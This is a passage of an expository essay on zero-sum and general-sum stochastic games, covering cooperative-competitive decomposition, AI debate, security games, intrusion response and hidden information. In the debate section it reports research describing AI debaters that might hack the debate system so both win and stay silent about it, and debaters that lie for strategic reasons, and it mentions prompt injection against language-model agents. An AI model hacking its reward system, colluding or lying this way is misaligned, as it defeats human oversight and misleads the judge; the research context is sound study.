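Repetition changes much less if the game as a whole stays zero-sum. *Equilibrium Outcomes of Repeated Two-Person, Zero-Sum Games* considers subgame perfect equilibria, which remain equilibria after every possible history of play. If the repeated game is zero-sum in every period, the players in such an equilibrium play an equilibrium of the one-turn game each time.

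The tuple that defines a stochastic game contains a single discount factor γ, so both players discount future rewards equally. This is reasonable if γ reflects the chance that some outside event ends the game, since that event ends it for both players. If γ reflects impatience, two agents have no particular reason to share it.

### What opposition rules out

If the objectives are opposed over the whole game, every outcome is *Pareto-efficient*, meaning that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other. If the payoffs are u and −u, anything that raises one lowers the other. Even very bad play is efficient in this sense. For example, if a runner walks into the blocker's arms, the outcome is efficient because the blocker gains exactly what the runner loses.

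In a zero-sum game, the players have no use for agreements. If a treaty would make one of them better off, the other should refuse to sign. Neither can threaten to make both of them worse off, since no such outcome exists. Fighting can't be wasteful either, because whatever one side loses in the model, the other gains. Littman admits that the zero-sum restriction makes it "impossible to consider important phenomena such as cooperation". It also excludes blackmail, mutual deterrence and wars that ruin both sides, which are arguably the more worrying omissions in a model of conflict.

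### Splitting a payoff into shared and opposed parts

Most conflicts involve both shared and opposed interests. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, separate them with a formula that applies to any pair of payoffs (a, b):

(a, b) = ((a + b)/2, (a + b)/2) + ((a − b)/2, (b − a)/2)

The first part is a team game, in which both players get the same payoff, and the second is a zero-sum game. Kalai and Kalai call this the cooperative-competitive, or *coco*, decomposition.

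Suppose two agents sabotage each other and end up with payoffs of −1 and −3. These payoffs decompose into a shared loss of 2 each and a zero-sum part of (+1, −1). A zero-sum model keeps only the second part, so the sabotage looks like a win for player 1, even though player 1 is worse off than if neither had sabotaged the other.

In Kalai and Kalai's main example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. Player 1 makes $3 per customer and player 2 makes $1. If they choose the same place, they split the customers equally.

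| | Player 2 at airport | Player 2 at beach |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 at airport | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| Player 1 at beach | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Each vendor earns more at the beach whatever the other does, so both go there and make $400 in total. They could have made $680 if player 2 had gone to the airport. The vendors get in each other's way without wishing each other harm, much like AI agents whose users have given them incompatible tasks.

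In the zero-sum part of this game, both vendors also choose the beach, and the payoffs are (100, −100). The best outcome of the team part gives each vendor 340. Adding these gives the *coco value*, (440, 240). To achieve it, player 1 takes the beach, player 2 takes the airport, and player 1 pays player 2 $160. The vendors should choose the locations that are best in the team part, then use the zero-sum part to decide how to split the proceeds.

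That split accounts for how well each side could do in a fight. In the sabotage example, suppose player 1 can impose the outcome (−1, −3) and the alternative is peace at (0, 0). The coco value is then (1, −1), so player 2 pays 1 to be left alone. Carrying out the threat would hurt player 1 too, so player 2 has a reason to pay only if player 1 can commit to it. This is a slightly uncomfortable recommendation to give an arbitrator, because it rewards extortion, but it shows how an act that hurts both sides can give one of them bargaining power.

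Kalai and Kalai note that their solution requires binding agreements, side payments, and players who value money in proportion to its amount. *Coco-Q* (Sodomka, Hilliard and colleagues, 2013) extended the solution to stochastic games and gave a variant of Q-learning that provably converges to the coco values. Littman, who had set cooperation aside nearly twenty years earlier, was a coauthor.

If the shared part is small, a zero-sum model may be close enough. *Monotone Near-Zero-Sum Games* (2025) defines a class of games near the zero-sum case and solves them as a sequence of zero-sum problems. But small departures can add up over many turns. Suppose R₁ + R₂ is never further than ε from zero, and both players use equilibrium policies of the zero-sum game with rewards R₁ and −R₁. Player 2 can then gain up to 2ε/(1 − γ) by switching to another policy. With ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.2 when γ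 = 0.9 and 2 when γ = 0.99. A bound of 2 is too large to be useful in a game like the two-door game, where the most anyone can win is 1.

### Games with designed rewards

In a board game, the rules determine who won, and a programmer can give the winner 1 and the loser −1. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) acknowledges that few problems have this form by default. AI debate is an attempt to convert many more problems into this form.

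*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two agents see a question, and each gives an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human then decides which of them said the most useful true things. Each agent tries to maximise its probability of winning. Because only one can win, their rewards are opposed even if they give the same answer.

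Opposed objectives give each agent a reason to expose the other's errors. In one of the paper's examples, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the human's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The human doesn't need to know about passports in advance, as long as the agent who benefits from mentioning them does so.

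Debate between two opposed agents can let a weak judge settle hard questions. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes lie below some huge number. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of those counts is false too, and her opponent Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can test. In theory, with optimal play and a judge limited to polynomial time, debate can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory, while judging answers directly works only for questions in NP.

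All of this depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that in a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They regard this as an empirical question, and their evidence was a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two agents competed to convince a judge, an image classifier that could see only a few pixels. The competition raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

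The zero-sum design also helps when agents remember earlier debates. Irving and colleagues argue that memory gives the agents no reason to go easy on each other, because neither can gain in a zero-sum game by treating the debates as connected. But they also note that a sufficiently capable agent might end this opposition by hacking the system that runs the debate so that both agents win forever. The other agent could win the current debate by reporting the hack, but it would gain more by staying silent.

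Agents may also not be fully opposed if they care about something besides the designed reward. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models debaters who know which of two answers is true and commit to one in turn, each seeing the earlier choices. The human accepts the answer more debaters chose, then picks a winner at random from those debaters. Each debater wants to win, but also cares very slightly whether the human ends up right.

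Suppose the true answer is slightly easier to support, and the debaters slightly prefer the human to be wrong. With two debaters, the second can beat a lie by telling the truth, so both tell the truth. With three, the majority wins. If the first two disagree, the third has the same chance of being picked whichever side it joins, so it follows its slight preference for the human to be wrong and lies. The others foresee this, so all three lie. More generally, an even number of debaters all tell the truth and an odd number all lie. If instead the false answer is easier to support and the debaters slightly prefer the human to be right, the pattern reverses.

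The model assumes perfectly rational debaters and a human who updates mechanically, so I wouldn't take odd and even numbers as practical advice.

 With two debaters, though, the contest for the prize outweighs the small stake, which is some support for the two-player design.

Designers can also choose not to set agents against each other. *The Alignment Waltz* (2025) contrasts zero-sum debate and attacker-defender training with its own positive-sum method, which rewards both agents for responses that are safe without refusing too much.

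### Attackers and defenders

Nobody designs a real attacker's payoffs, so they may not be the exact opposite of the defender's. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) study models behind two deployed systems: ARMOR, which helps to schedule police checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport, and IRIS, which assigns US air marshals to flights. They say plainly that the deployed games are not zero-sum. In the models, the defender spreads limited resources over a set of targets and the attacker picks one to hit. Guarding a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, but not necessarily by equal amounts. An attacker may care about the cost of the attack or a target's propaganda value, which may matter little to the defender.

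They are usually *Stackelberg games*, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower observes it and then responds. The follower sees the leader's probabilities but not the random draw, like an attacker who watches an airport for weeks but doesn't know where the dogs will be tomorrow. Korzhyk and colleagues use this table, which lists the leader's payoff first, to show how committing can help the leader.

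| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the players move simultaneously, the leader plays a, which is better for it in both columns. The follower therefore plays c, and each gets 1. If the leader instead commits to tossing a fair coin between a and b, the follower gets an average of 1/2 from either reply. By convention it breaks the tie in the leader's favour and plays d, which gives the leader an average of 2.5. This result barely depends on the convention, since the leader could make d strictly better for the follower by playing b slightly more than half the time.

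In a zero-sum game, a leader who can randomise neither gains nor loses by committing first. By the minimax theorem, it gets the value of the game whether it commits first or both players move at once. Committing can help in other games because the follower's aims aren't simply the opposite of the leader's, so the leader can steer it towards a reply that suits them both.

To steer the attacker, the defender has to know what the attacker wants, and inferring that is a separate problem. The defender may also not know whether the attacker is watching. Korzhyk and colleagues found that this second uncertainty often doesn't matter. If a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it, then every optimal commitment is also a Nash equilibrium policy, so it works whether or not the attacker is watching. The airport game meets this condition. The result often fails when the attacker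 can attack several targets at once.

Attack costs also make deterrence possible. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues, 2026) models AI-assisted cyberattacks in which an attack costs c, brings a benefit b if it succeeds, and fails against a defended target with probability p. The expected payoff of attacking a defended target is −c + b(1 − p), which is negative once p exceeds 1 − c/b. If the benefit is 1 and the cost is 0.2, attacking is unprofitable when the defence stops more than 80% of attacks. If the cost rises to 0.45, that threshold falls to 55%.

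A zero-sum model without costs has no such threshold, because any attack with a chance of success is worth trying. You could add the attacker's costs, but to keep the sum at zero you would have to count them as gains for the defender. Unlike most security teams, the defender would then welcome attacks that are likely to fail.

*Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) also models network defence as general-sum rather than zero-sum, because "the two players value the same outcome differently". One of its simulators is a network of language-model agents that an attacker can subvert through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in the text the agents read.

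### Assuming the worst, and what it costs

A defender can reply that it doesn't need to know what the attacker wants. Let u₁(π₁, π₂) be player 1's expected total payoff when the players use policies π₁ and π₂, and let π₁* be a maximin policy for player 1. Then for every policy π₂,

u₁(π₁*, π₂) ≥ min over π₂′ of u₁(π₁*, π₂′) = v₁

Player 2's rewards don't appear in this line, so the floor v₁ holds whether player 2 is an enemy, an agent with unrelated goals, or a program with a bug. To find π₁*, we solve the zero-sum game with rewards R₁ and −R₁, whatever player 2's real rewards are. I think this is the best argument for the zero-sum model.

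 Used this way, it describes a standard that the defender sets for itself, and makes no claim about the opponent's motives.

*Where to Hide the Traps* (Mohamed and Al-Kuwari, 2026) applies a zero-sum game to quantum computing. A client sends a computation to a remote quantum computer that may be faulty or malicious. To catch errors, the client hides "trap" qubits, whose results it can predict, among the real ones. If it places traps in proportion to the damage that tampering could do at each position, there is an upper limit on the chance that it accepts a wrong answer, whatever the server does.

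The guarantee holds only if the model of the damage is pessimistic enough. Mohamed and Al-Kuwari also solved the game under the optimistic assumption that tampering with several positions does no more damage than tampering with the most damaging one alone. The resulting policy leaves the low-damage positions without traps. If the damage accumulates, a server can tamper with all of those positions at once and corrupt the answer with no risk of detection.

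Even when a maximin policy's guarantee holds, the guaranteed payoff may be low. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the maximin policy is to defect, which guarantees −3, while mutual cooperation would give each player −1. Kalai and Kalai's *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2011) gives a simpler example, in which one player chooses between declining, which gives both players 0, and making a sacrifice, which gives it −1 and the other player 3. A cautious player declines. If a binding agreement required the other player to transfer 2 in return for the sacrifice, both would end up with 1.

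In a zero-sum game, it is accurate to assume the worst case, because whatever hurts you helps your opponent. In other games, the worst case can include things that no sensible opponent would do, and planning for it can rule out most of the useful things an agent might do. For example, a driver who plans for other drivers to cause a crash, even if they would be hurt themselves, would have to stay at home. In any Nash equilibrium, each player gets at least its floor, the payoff its maximin policy guarantees, because otherwise it would switch to that policy. The floor is often much less than the player could get.

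Knowing the attacker's aims can help a defender a lot. Korzhyk and colleagues describe a defender with one guard and three targets that appeal equally to the attacker. The defender's maximin policy guards them with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. These probabilities are right if, for example, the defender gets 1, 2 and 3 for catching the attacker at the three targets and 0 for missing it. The defender then averages 6/11, or about 0.55, wherever the attacker goes. But because the attacker likes the targets equally, it will choose the least guarded one. The defender can therefore guard each target about a third of the time, with slightly less on the third, and average nearly 1 when the attacker goes there.

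Caution has a drawback against weak opponents too, even in a true zero-sum game. In Littman's soccer experiment, the minimax-Q and Q-learning policies that trained against the random player beat it about equally often, but in 100,000 steps the minimax-Q policy completed only about 6,500 games, while the Q-learning policy completed 11,300. The minimax-Q policy took longer to score because it was guarding against clever defences that its opponent never used.

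An agent can also accept a lower guaranteed result in exchange for a better one against the opponent it expects. Suppose the maximin runner in the two-door game suspects that the blocker always guards left, and lowers its own probability of going left from 0.760 to 0.7. It gets (1 − 0.7)/(1 − 0.9 × 0.7), or about 0.811, if it is right, but only 0.7 if the blocker always guards right. Compared with the guaranteed 0.760, it gains 0.051 or loses 0.060, so the change raises its expected result only if it is at least 54% sure of its guess.

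## Full observability and what hiding changes

A maximin policy gives probabilities for the actions in each state, so a player can follow it only if it can see which state it is in. The theory so far has assumed *full observability*, meaning that both players see the current state before they act and see each other's action after each turn. A player can hide only the action it is about to take. This assumption doesn't fit an intruder in a computer network, which does best when nobody knows it is there.

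The Mars rover with a saboteur on its planet could lack several kinds of information:

- **The state.** Rocks may already block the detour, somewhere the rover can't see.
- **The saboteur's actions.** The rover may see every rock and still not know which ones the saboteur moved.
- **The payoffs.** The saboteur may know which site holds the valuable samples when the rover doesn't.
- **The saboteur's existence.** The rover may put the rockfalls down to chance.

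In a discounted zero-sum game with visible states, the best policies depend only on the current state, so a player can guarantee the value of the game without seeing the opponent's actions. But some methods do require seeing them. Minimax-Q uses the opponent's action in every update, and the near-optimal policy for the Big Match counts the opponent's past choices. An unseen action can also have a hidden effect, such as a backdoor in a server, in which case part of the state is hidden too.

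As Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan (2019) point out in *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, players in most real interactions don't know all the parameters of the game, sometimes including their own payoffs or who their opponents are. A modeller can usually treat these unknowns as hidden state. Unknown payoffs become a fixed part of the state, and uncertainty about whether there is an opponent can be represented by two states, one with an opponent and one without. This fails if a player assigns zero probability to having an opponent. Updating on evidence multiplies the prior probability, so a prior of zero stays at zero, and a rover that has ruled out sabotage will never suspect it.

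### Why hiding pays

In a zero-sum game, a player never does worse by hiding information from the other. Suppose player 2 stops receiving some signal. It could always have ignored the signal, so every policy it can still use was available before. Player 1 therefore faces no new replies, and its worst case stays the same or improves.

In the two-door game, the runner gets its entire 0.760 from hiding its choice, since a blocker who saw that choice in advance would hold the runner to 0.

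Shared interests can reverse this. If two players each get 10 for choosing the same letter, each wants the other to see its choice. But an agent whose only aim is to make another fail has no such reason to reveal its choices.

### Using a secret gives it away

In the 1960s, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out what a secret is worth over many turns. According to *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2015), their theory began in reports to the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In their best-known example, a single fair coin flip determines which of two payoff tables, A or B, the players use on every turn. The entries are player 1's payoffs.

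| | A, Left | A, Right | B, Left | B, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Player 1 knows which table they are using. Player 2 doesn't, and it sees player 1's actions but not the payoffs.

If player 1 uses its knowledge in the obvious way, playing Top in A and Bottom in B, it earns 1/2 on average on the first turn, whatever player 2 does. But player 2 can then infer the table from that move. It plays Right from then on if it saw Top, or Left if it saw Bottom, and player 1 never earns anything again.

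Player 1 could instead act as if it knew nothing. In the average of the two tables, Top-Left and Bottom-Right each have a payoff of 1/2, so tossing a coin each turn guarantees an expected payoff of 1/4 per turn. Its actions reveal nothing, so it can keep earning 1/4 indefinitely. The two approaches earn the same total over two turns, and ignoring the secret earns more in any longer game.

In the long run, player 1 can't average more than 1/4. Whenever it acts on its knowledge of the table, it changes the probability p that player 2 assigns to table A. That probability can't keep changing forever, and once it settles, player 1 earns at most p(1 − p), the amount it would earn if neither player knew the table. For any p, this is at most 1/4.

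With discounting, player 1 can still gain by revealing a little of what it knows. Suppose it plays Top on the first turn with probability 0.53 in A and 0.47 in B, then hides its knowledge. It gets 0.265 on the first turn and 0.2491 on each later turn. Compared with hiding from the start, it gains 0.015 once and loses 0.0009 on every later turn. The discounted losses add up to 0.008 when γ = 0.9, so revealing a little is worthwhile, but to 0.089 when γ = 0.99, which is more than the gain.

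A player sometimes does better by using its private knowledge openly than by hiding it. If we replace each 1 in the table with −1, player 1 can play Bottom in A and Top in B and lose nothing, even though this reveals to player 2 whether the game is A or B. If player 1 hid its knowledge, it would lose an average of 1/4 per turn.

In a third example, which Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues also take from Aumann and Maschler, table A gives player 1 1 for Top-Left and 2 for Bottom-Right, table B gives −2 and −1 for the same pairs, and all other pairs give 0. When the tables are equally likely, player 1 gets 0 by ignoring the secret. If it reveals the secret, it gets 2/3 in A and −2/3 in B, which also averages 0. Player 1 does better by revealing A half of the time when A is the table, and otherwise acting as it would in B. If player 2 sees no revelation, it then gives A a probability of 1/3, and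 player 1 can guarantee 0 at those odds. Player 1 gets 2/3 in the quarter of games where it reveals A, so it averages 1/6 overall.

Aumann and Maschler's theorem covers all three cases. The value of the one-turn game in which neither player knows the table is a function of p. The value of the long game is the smallest concave function of p that is never below the first function. Player 1 hides its knowledge at values of p where the two functions are equal and reveals some of it where they differ.

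All this assumes that the hidden state stays the same. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues study games in which it sometimes changes, so what player 2 has learned goes out of date. The informed player then alternates between revealing and hiding what it knows, and can benefit from that knowledge more than once.

### Beliefs and thresholds

A *partially observed stochastic game* is a stochastic game in which at least one player sees only signals about the state. Its tuple adds a set of possible signals for each player and a rule giving the probability of each signal. Memory now matters, because old signals are evidence about the current state. A player can often condense that evidence into a *belief*, the probabilities it assigns to what it can't see.

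Suppose a network's defender thinks there is a 0.1 chance that an intruder is inside. Its alarm system raises an alert in 60% of turns with an intruder present and in 10% of turns without one. After one alert, Bayes' rule gives

0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.4

A second alert raises the belief to 0.4 × 0.6 / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.8. A quiet turn lowers it, since quiet turns are more common without an intruder.

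If the defender shuts down access when its belief reaches 0.5, it takes two alerts in a row to trigger a shutdown. An attacker who knows the threshold and can see the alerts can work until the first one, then pause. After two turns without an alert, the defender's belief has fallen from 0.4 to 0.12, and the attacker can start again.

The defender's estimates are also wrong by then, because they assume that an intruder keeps setting off alerts at the same rate. A correct belief depends on the attacker's policy, and the attacker's best policy depends on how the defender responds to its beliefs, so we have to solve for both together. In the solution, the defender will often act at random at some beliefs, so that the attacker can't tell exactly how much it can do before the defender responds.

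### An intrusion-response game

In *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers*, Hammar and Stadler (2023) approximately solved a game of this kind and tested the solution on a replica of an organisation's network. The game's three states are no intrusion, intrusion under way, and game over. Each turn, each player chooses to "continue" or "stop". The attacker's first stop starts the intrusion, and its second ends the intrusion and the game.

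The defender has seven stops, which trigger increasingly drastic measures in a fixed order. It first revokes user certificates, then blacklists suspicious addresses, then drops more and more kinds of traffic. The last stop blocks the gateway, which shuts out customers as well as the attacker and ends the game. With l stops left, an intrusion fails each turn with probability 1/(2l), which is 1/14 at the start and 1/2 when one stop remains.

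The defender gains 20/l for a stop during an intrusion, loses 2/l for a stop when there is no intrusion, and loses 1 for each turn it lets an intrusion continue. The attacker's payoffs are the opposite, and both players have a discount factor of 0.99. Because the game is zero-sum, the attacker gains from false alarms, which a real intruder might not care about.

The defender sees only a weighted count of alerts from its intrusion-detection system. The attacker sees the state, the alerts and everything the defender has done, so it can work out the defender's belief.

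Hammar and Stadler proved that if higher alert counts are always stronger evidence of an intrusion, then for any attacker policy the defender has a best response that uses thresholds. The defender stops when its belief that there is an intrusion is high enough, and this threshold never falls as it uses up its stops. If the defender is more likely to stop the more it suspects an intrusion, the attacker also has a best response that uses thresholds. The attacker starts an intrusion only when the defender is unlikely to stop, and gives up when the defender is likely to.

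These results reduce the search for a policy to finding a few numbers. Hammar and Stadler found them by fictitious self-play, a form of fictitious play in which the players learn their best responses from simulated games. At many beliefs, the learned policies randomize between actions.

The replica had 31 devices, with simulated customers who came and went and an attacker who ran real scans, password-guessing attacks and exploits. Hammar and Stadler recorded 23,000 turns of 30 seconds each to estimate the distribution of alerts with and without an intrusion. The two distributions overlap heavily. Most turns of both kinds produce fewer than 1,000 weighted alerts, so the defender often learns little from a single count.

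They compared the learned policy with two fixed rules. One stops at any alert, and the other stops once Snort, a widely used detection system, has dropped 100 packets. They also included an ideal defender who knows when the intrusion starts.

Both fixed rules did worse as the attacker adapted to them, while the learned policy improved. Intrusions lasted about two turns against the learned policy and three against the Snort rule. They lasted almost no time against the any-alert rule, but only because it tended to use up all its stops before an intrusion began, which also blocked nearly all the customers. The learned policy blocked the most attacker traffic and only slightly more customer traffic than the Snort rule.

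The attacker also turned out to prefer an unsure defender. The defender does worst when its belief is around 0.25. At a belief of 1, the defender is certain to act, so the attacker does best to withdraw, which leaves both with 0. At beliefs above 0.25, the defender might use up its measures before the attacker has achieved anything.

This is good evidence that a defender should plan for an opponent who adapts, but the attacker could adapt only its timing. During an intrusion it drew its commands at random from a fixed list, and once it withdrew it couldn't come back. Hammar and Stadler didn't test the policies on a live network, for safety reasons. The defender also had accurate estimates of the alert rates, which it might not have against an attacker with new methods.

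### An attacker who sees everything

The model assumes that the attacker can read the defender's alarm logs, which few real intruders can do. In an earlier version of the work, *Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping*, Hammar and Stadler (2022) explain that they want a defence that holds against any attacker, including one with inside information about the monitoring. By the argument about lost signals, a policy that guarantees some payoff against an attacker who sees everything guarantees at least as much against one who sees less.

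Under full observability, the defender gives up whatever it could gain from the attacker's ignorance. Suppose two routes lead to a server and the defender can guard only one. An unguarded attack succeeds 90% of the time on the left and 50% of the time on the right, and a guarded attack always fails. If the attacker can see the guard, the defender should guard the left and accept that attacks on the right will succeed half the time. But if the defender can make the attacker believe the guard is on the left, it can guard the right and stop every attack. An attacker who sees through the trick goes left and succeeds 90% of the time, so the trick is better than openly guarding the left only if it works more than four times in nine.

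In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, Kouam and Rass (2026) compare attackers who see where the defender has put its detectors, attackers who have uncertain beliefs about the placement, and attackers who know nothing. They prove that a defender who plans for an attacker with uncertain beliefs never does worse, on average, than in the worst case, where the attacker sees the placement. This holds because the defender could always use the placement that is best in the worst case, and that placement does at least as well against an attacker who can't see it.

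However, the defender has to know how the attacker's beliefs are distributed. Kouam and Rass justify this assumption by having the defender shape those beliefs itself, through deliberate leaks and false traces. A defender who misjudges those beliefs has no such guarantee, as with the failed trick above.

Their defender also never randomises, because they think administrators need clear instructions. This makes the all-seeing attacker more dangerous than necessary. If the defender randomised, the attacker would learn only its probabilities, and in a zero-sum game revealing those does not hurt the defender.

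The other reason to assume an all-seeing attacker is that it makes the game much easier to solve. An attacker that sees all of the defender's signals can compute the defender's belief, so it doesn't have to guess what the defender knows. The belief can then replace the hidden state in an equation like Shapley's. In the intrusion game, the state in that equation is just the belief, which is one number between 0 and 1, and the number of stops remaining.

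If each side has private signals, the attacker needs a belief about what the defender believes, the defender needs a belief about that, and so on. *The value of Markov Chain Games with incomplete information on both* (2012) cites Aumann and Maschler's finding that an infinitely repeated game may have no value when each player has private information. *A 2-Person Game with Lack of Information on 1½ Sides* shows that such a game can have no value even if one player knows the payoffs fully but is unsure what the other believes. When there is no value, it matters again who has to announce a policy first. Finite games that end after a fixed number of turns still have a value.

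*Scalable Learning of Intrusion Response through Recursive Decomposition*, a later paper by Hammar and Stadler (2023), drops the assumption that the attacker sees everything. Both sides see the same alerts, but only the attacker knows which machines it has found and compromised, and only the defender knows how it has arranged the machines. With ten network zones, each machine can be in 40 conditions, so ten machines together have about 10¹⁶ possible states.

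Hammar and Stadler make this manageable by splitting the game into one small game per machine and solving them in parallel. The split requires each machine's condition to change independently of the others, so it leaves out an intruder who uses one compromised machine to break into the next.

### Solving games with hidden information

Planning with a hidden state is hard even for one agent. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that such planning over a limited number of turns is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. With no limit on turns, Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon later proved that no algorithm can always decide whether some policy earns more than a given amount. Games with hidden information include these problems as the special case in which the second player has no choices.

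Private payoffs can cause difficulty in a single-turn game if it isn't zero-sum. *Open problem* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a game in which a defender assigns guards to targets and an attacker privately knows how much it values each target. In October 2026, Conitzer posed as an open question whether a computer can always find an equilibrium in polynomial time.

In zero-sum games where both players have private information, the main obstacle is the number of things a player might have seen. With two actions and two signals per turn, a player can have 64 histories after three turns. A deterministic rule for the fourth turn assigns an action to each history, so there are 2⁶⁴ such rules, or about 18 billion billion.

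*HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues, 2022) extended methods based on Shapley-style equations to zero-sum partially observable games in general. *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (2025) showed how to convert any such game into a fully observed one without changing its value or equilibria. In the converted game, an imaginary planner chooses rules for both players, and the state is the probability of every combination of true state and private histories. Each update of the planner's values still required solving one large optimisation problem.

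Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye (2026), in *An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs*, reduced the computation needed for the updates by letting the planner choose player 1's rule first and player 2's second. The players still move simultaneously in the game itself. Once player 1's rule is fixed, finding player 2's best reply splits into separate small problems, one for each history player 2 might have seen. The table compares the time in seconds and the exploitability of the resulting policy for their method and the 2025 method on standard test games.

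| Game | 2025 method | Sequential method |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Tiger, 10 turns | 7,648 s, 0.05 | 287 s, 0.02 |
| MABC, 7 turns | 3,298 s, 0.04 | 178 s, 0.00 |
| Recycling, 10 turns | 23,798 s, 0.05 | 1,616 s, 0.00 |
| Recycling, 3 turns | 5 s, 0.00 | 27 s, 0.00 |

The new method is slower on some short games. Delage and colleagues' method ran out of time on all of these test games that lasted more than three turns.

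In October 2026 the same team published a different approach, *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs*. It keeps one policy per player, improves each only in the situations that the two policies lead to, and blends every improvement into the old policy. This made games of 100 turns feasible. On MABC, a game worth about 1.06, exploitability was 0.03, and the method was roughly five times as fast as CFR+, an algorithm best known from poker.

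The results on other games were weaker. On Recycling with 100 turns, exploitability was 0.68 in a game worth about 4.9. On Adversarial Tiger with 10 turns, it was 0.24, compared with 0.02 for the sequential method in the earlier paper. The October paper doesn't compare the two directly, and its figures for the 2025 method differ from the earlier ones, so different test conditions may explain part of the gap.

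These test games are far smaller than a real network. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) uses the same kind of model for an enterprise network, where the attacker and defender each see only part of what is happening. A network that large has too many private histories to list.

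## Shared dynamics and moves outside the model

The players of a stochastic game share one transition function, T. This assumes that both agents act on the same state, that both know how it changes, and that the model lists every move either can make.

### One state

A modeller can nearly always describe two agents with a single state, because the state can contain anything. For example, *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games* (Yueh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a predator-prey game in which neither player's moves affect where the other goes. The state is the pair of positions, and the players affect each other only through the reward, which depends on the distance between them.

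The model can also handle players that act at different speeds. If an attacker acts ten times as often as the defender, the modeller can use short turns and give the defender a choice only on every tenth one. The modeller can represent an intruder in a decoy copy of a network by treating the decoy as hidden state.

### A third door

Suppose the building in the two-door game has a third door that the blocker doesn't know about. The blocker guards the left door with probability 0.760 and the right door otherwise, which should hold the runner to 0.760. But the runner leaves by the third door on the first turn and gets 1. The blocker solved the two-door game correctly, but that game doesn't include the move the runner made.

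If the blocker had known about the door, and could catch the runner there as it can on the right, it could have held the runner to 5/6, or about 0.833, by guarding left two thirds of the time and each of the other doors one sixth of the time. So the runner gains 0.074 from the extra door and another 0.167 from the blocker not knowing about it.

The third door doesn't lower the runner's guarantee, even if the runner never uses it, because a blocker who guards that door leaves the other two open. A player's maximin guarantee is the most it can secure whatever the opponent does, so extra moves of the player's own can't lower it, but an extra move for the opponent can. If the blocker can in fact bolt both doors at once, the runner gets 0. Each player therefore needs a complete list of the other's moves, which is usually harder to get than a list of its own.

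Small errors in the probabilities matter less. If a meeting at the left door actually ends in capture 1% of the time, a runner that keeps its old policy gets 0.744 against a blocker that always guards left. If the true probability is 10%, the runner gets 0.625.

*Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (Hammar, 2024) gives a realistic example of a move missing from the defender's model. The defender detects an intrusion and blocks all incoming connections, which in that model is certain to stop the attack. But the attacker has already installed a backdoor that works through outgoing connections.

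### Learning the dynamics during play

A player who doesn't know the dynamics can learn them by playing, but it will make some mistakes early on. Researchers measure the resulting loss as *regret*, which is the total payoff from earning the value of the game on every turn, minus the player's actual payoff. If regret grows more slowly than the number of turns T, the average regret per turn shrinks towards 0.

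In *Learning Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Posterior Sampling*, Jafarnia-Jahromi, Jain and Nayyar (2021) proved a bound of this kind for games with long-run average rewards. The bound holds against any opponent, including one that remembers everything and changes its policy every turn. The learner knows the states, actions and rewards but not the transition probabilities. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible version of the dynamics, and updates it by Bayes' rule as it plays. The learner repeats three steps.

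1. It draws one version of the dynamics at random, according to its current probabilities.
2. It computes a maximin policy for that version and starts to play it.
3. It returns to step 1 once it has used this policy for one turn longer than the previous one, or once it has doubled its experience of some combination of state and actions.

The random draws make the learner explore, because it keeps trying policies suited to different versions for as long as several remain plausible.

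Ignoring logarithmic factors, the learner's regret over T turns is at most proportional to hS√(AT), where S is the number of states, A is the number of pairs of actions, and h limits how much the starting state can matter. Halving the bound on average regret per turn therefore takes about four times as many turns. The best earlier bound under the same conditions grew like T^(2/3), which would mean eight times as many.

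The result requires that the opponent can't trap the learner for good. Whatever stationary policy the opponent uses, the learner must have some way to get from any state to any other within a fixed average time. Otherwise, the learner might try an unfamiliar action and end up in a bad state where the opponent can keep it forever. It would then lose reward on every later turn, so its regret would grow in proportion to T. The learner can't reliably avoid such mistakes early on, when it doesn't yet know which actions are dangerous.

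Yueh and colleagues remove this condition by restarting the game every H turns, so that a trap lasts for one episode at most. Their learner uses the same sampling idea and may also be ignorant of the rewards. Over K episodes, with A and B now standing for the numbers of actions of the two players, its expected regret is at most

37HS √(ABKH log(SABKH))

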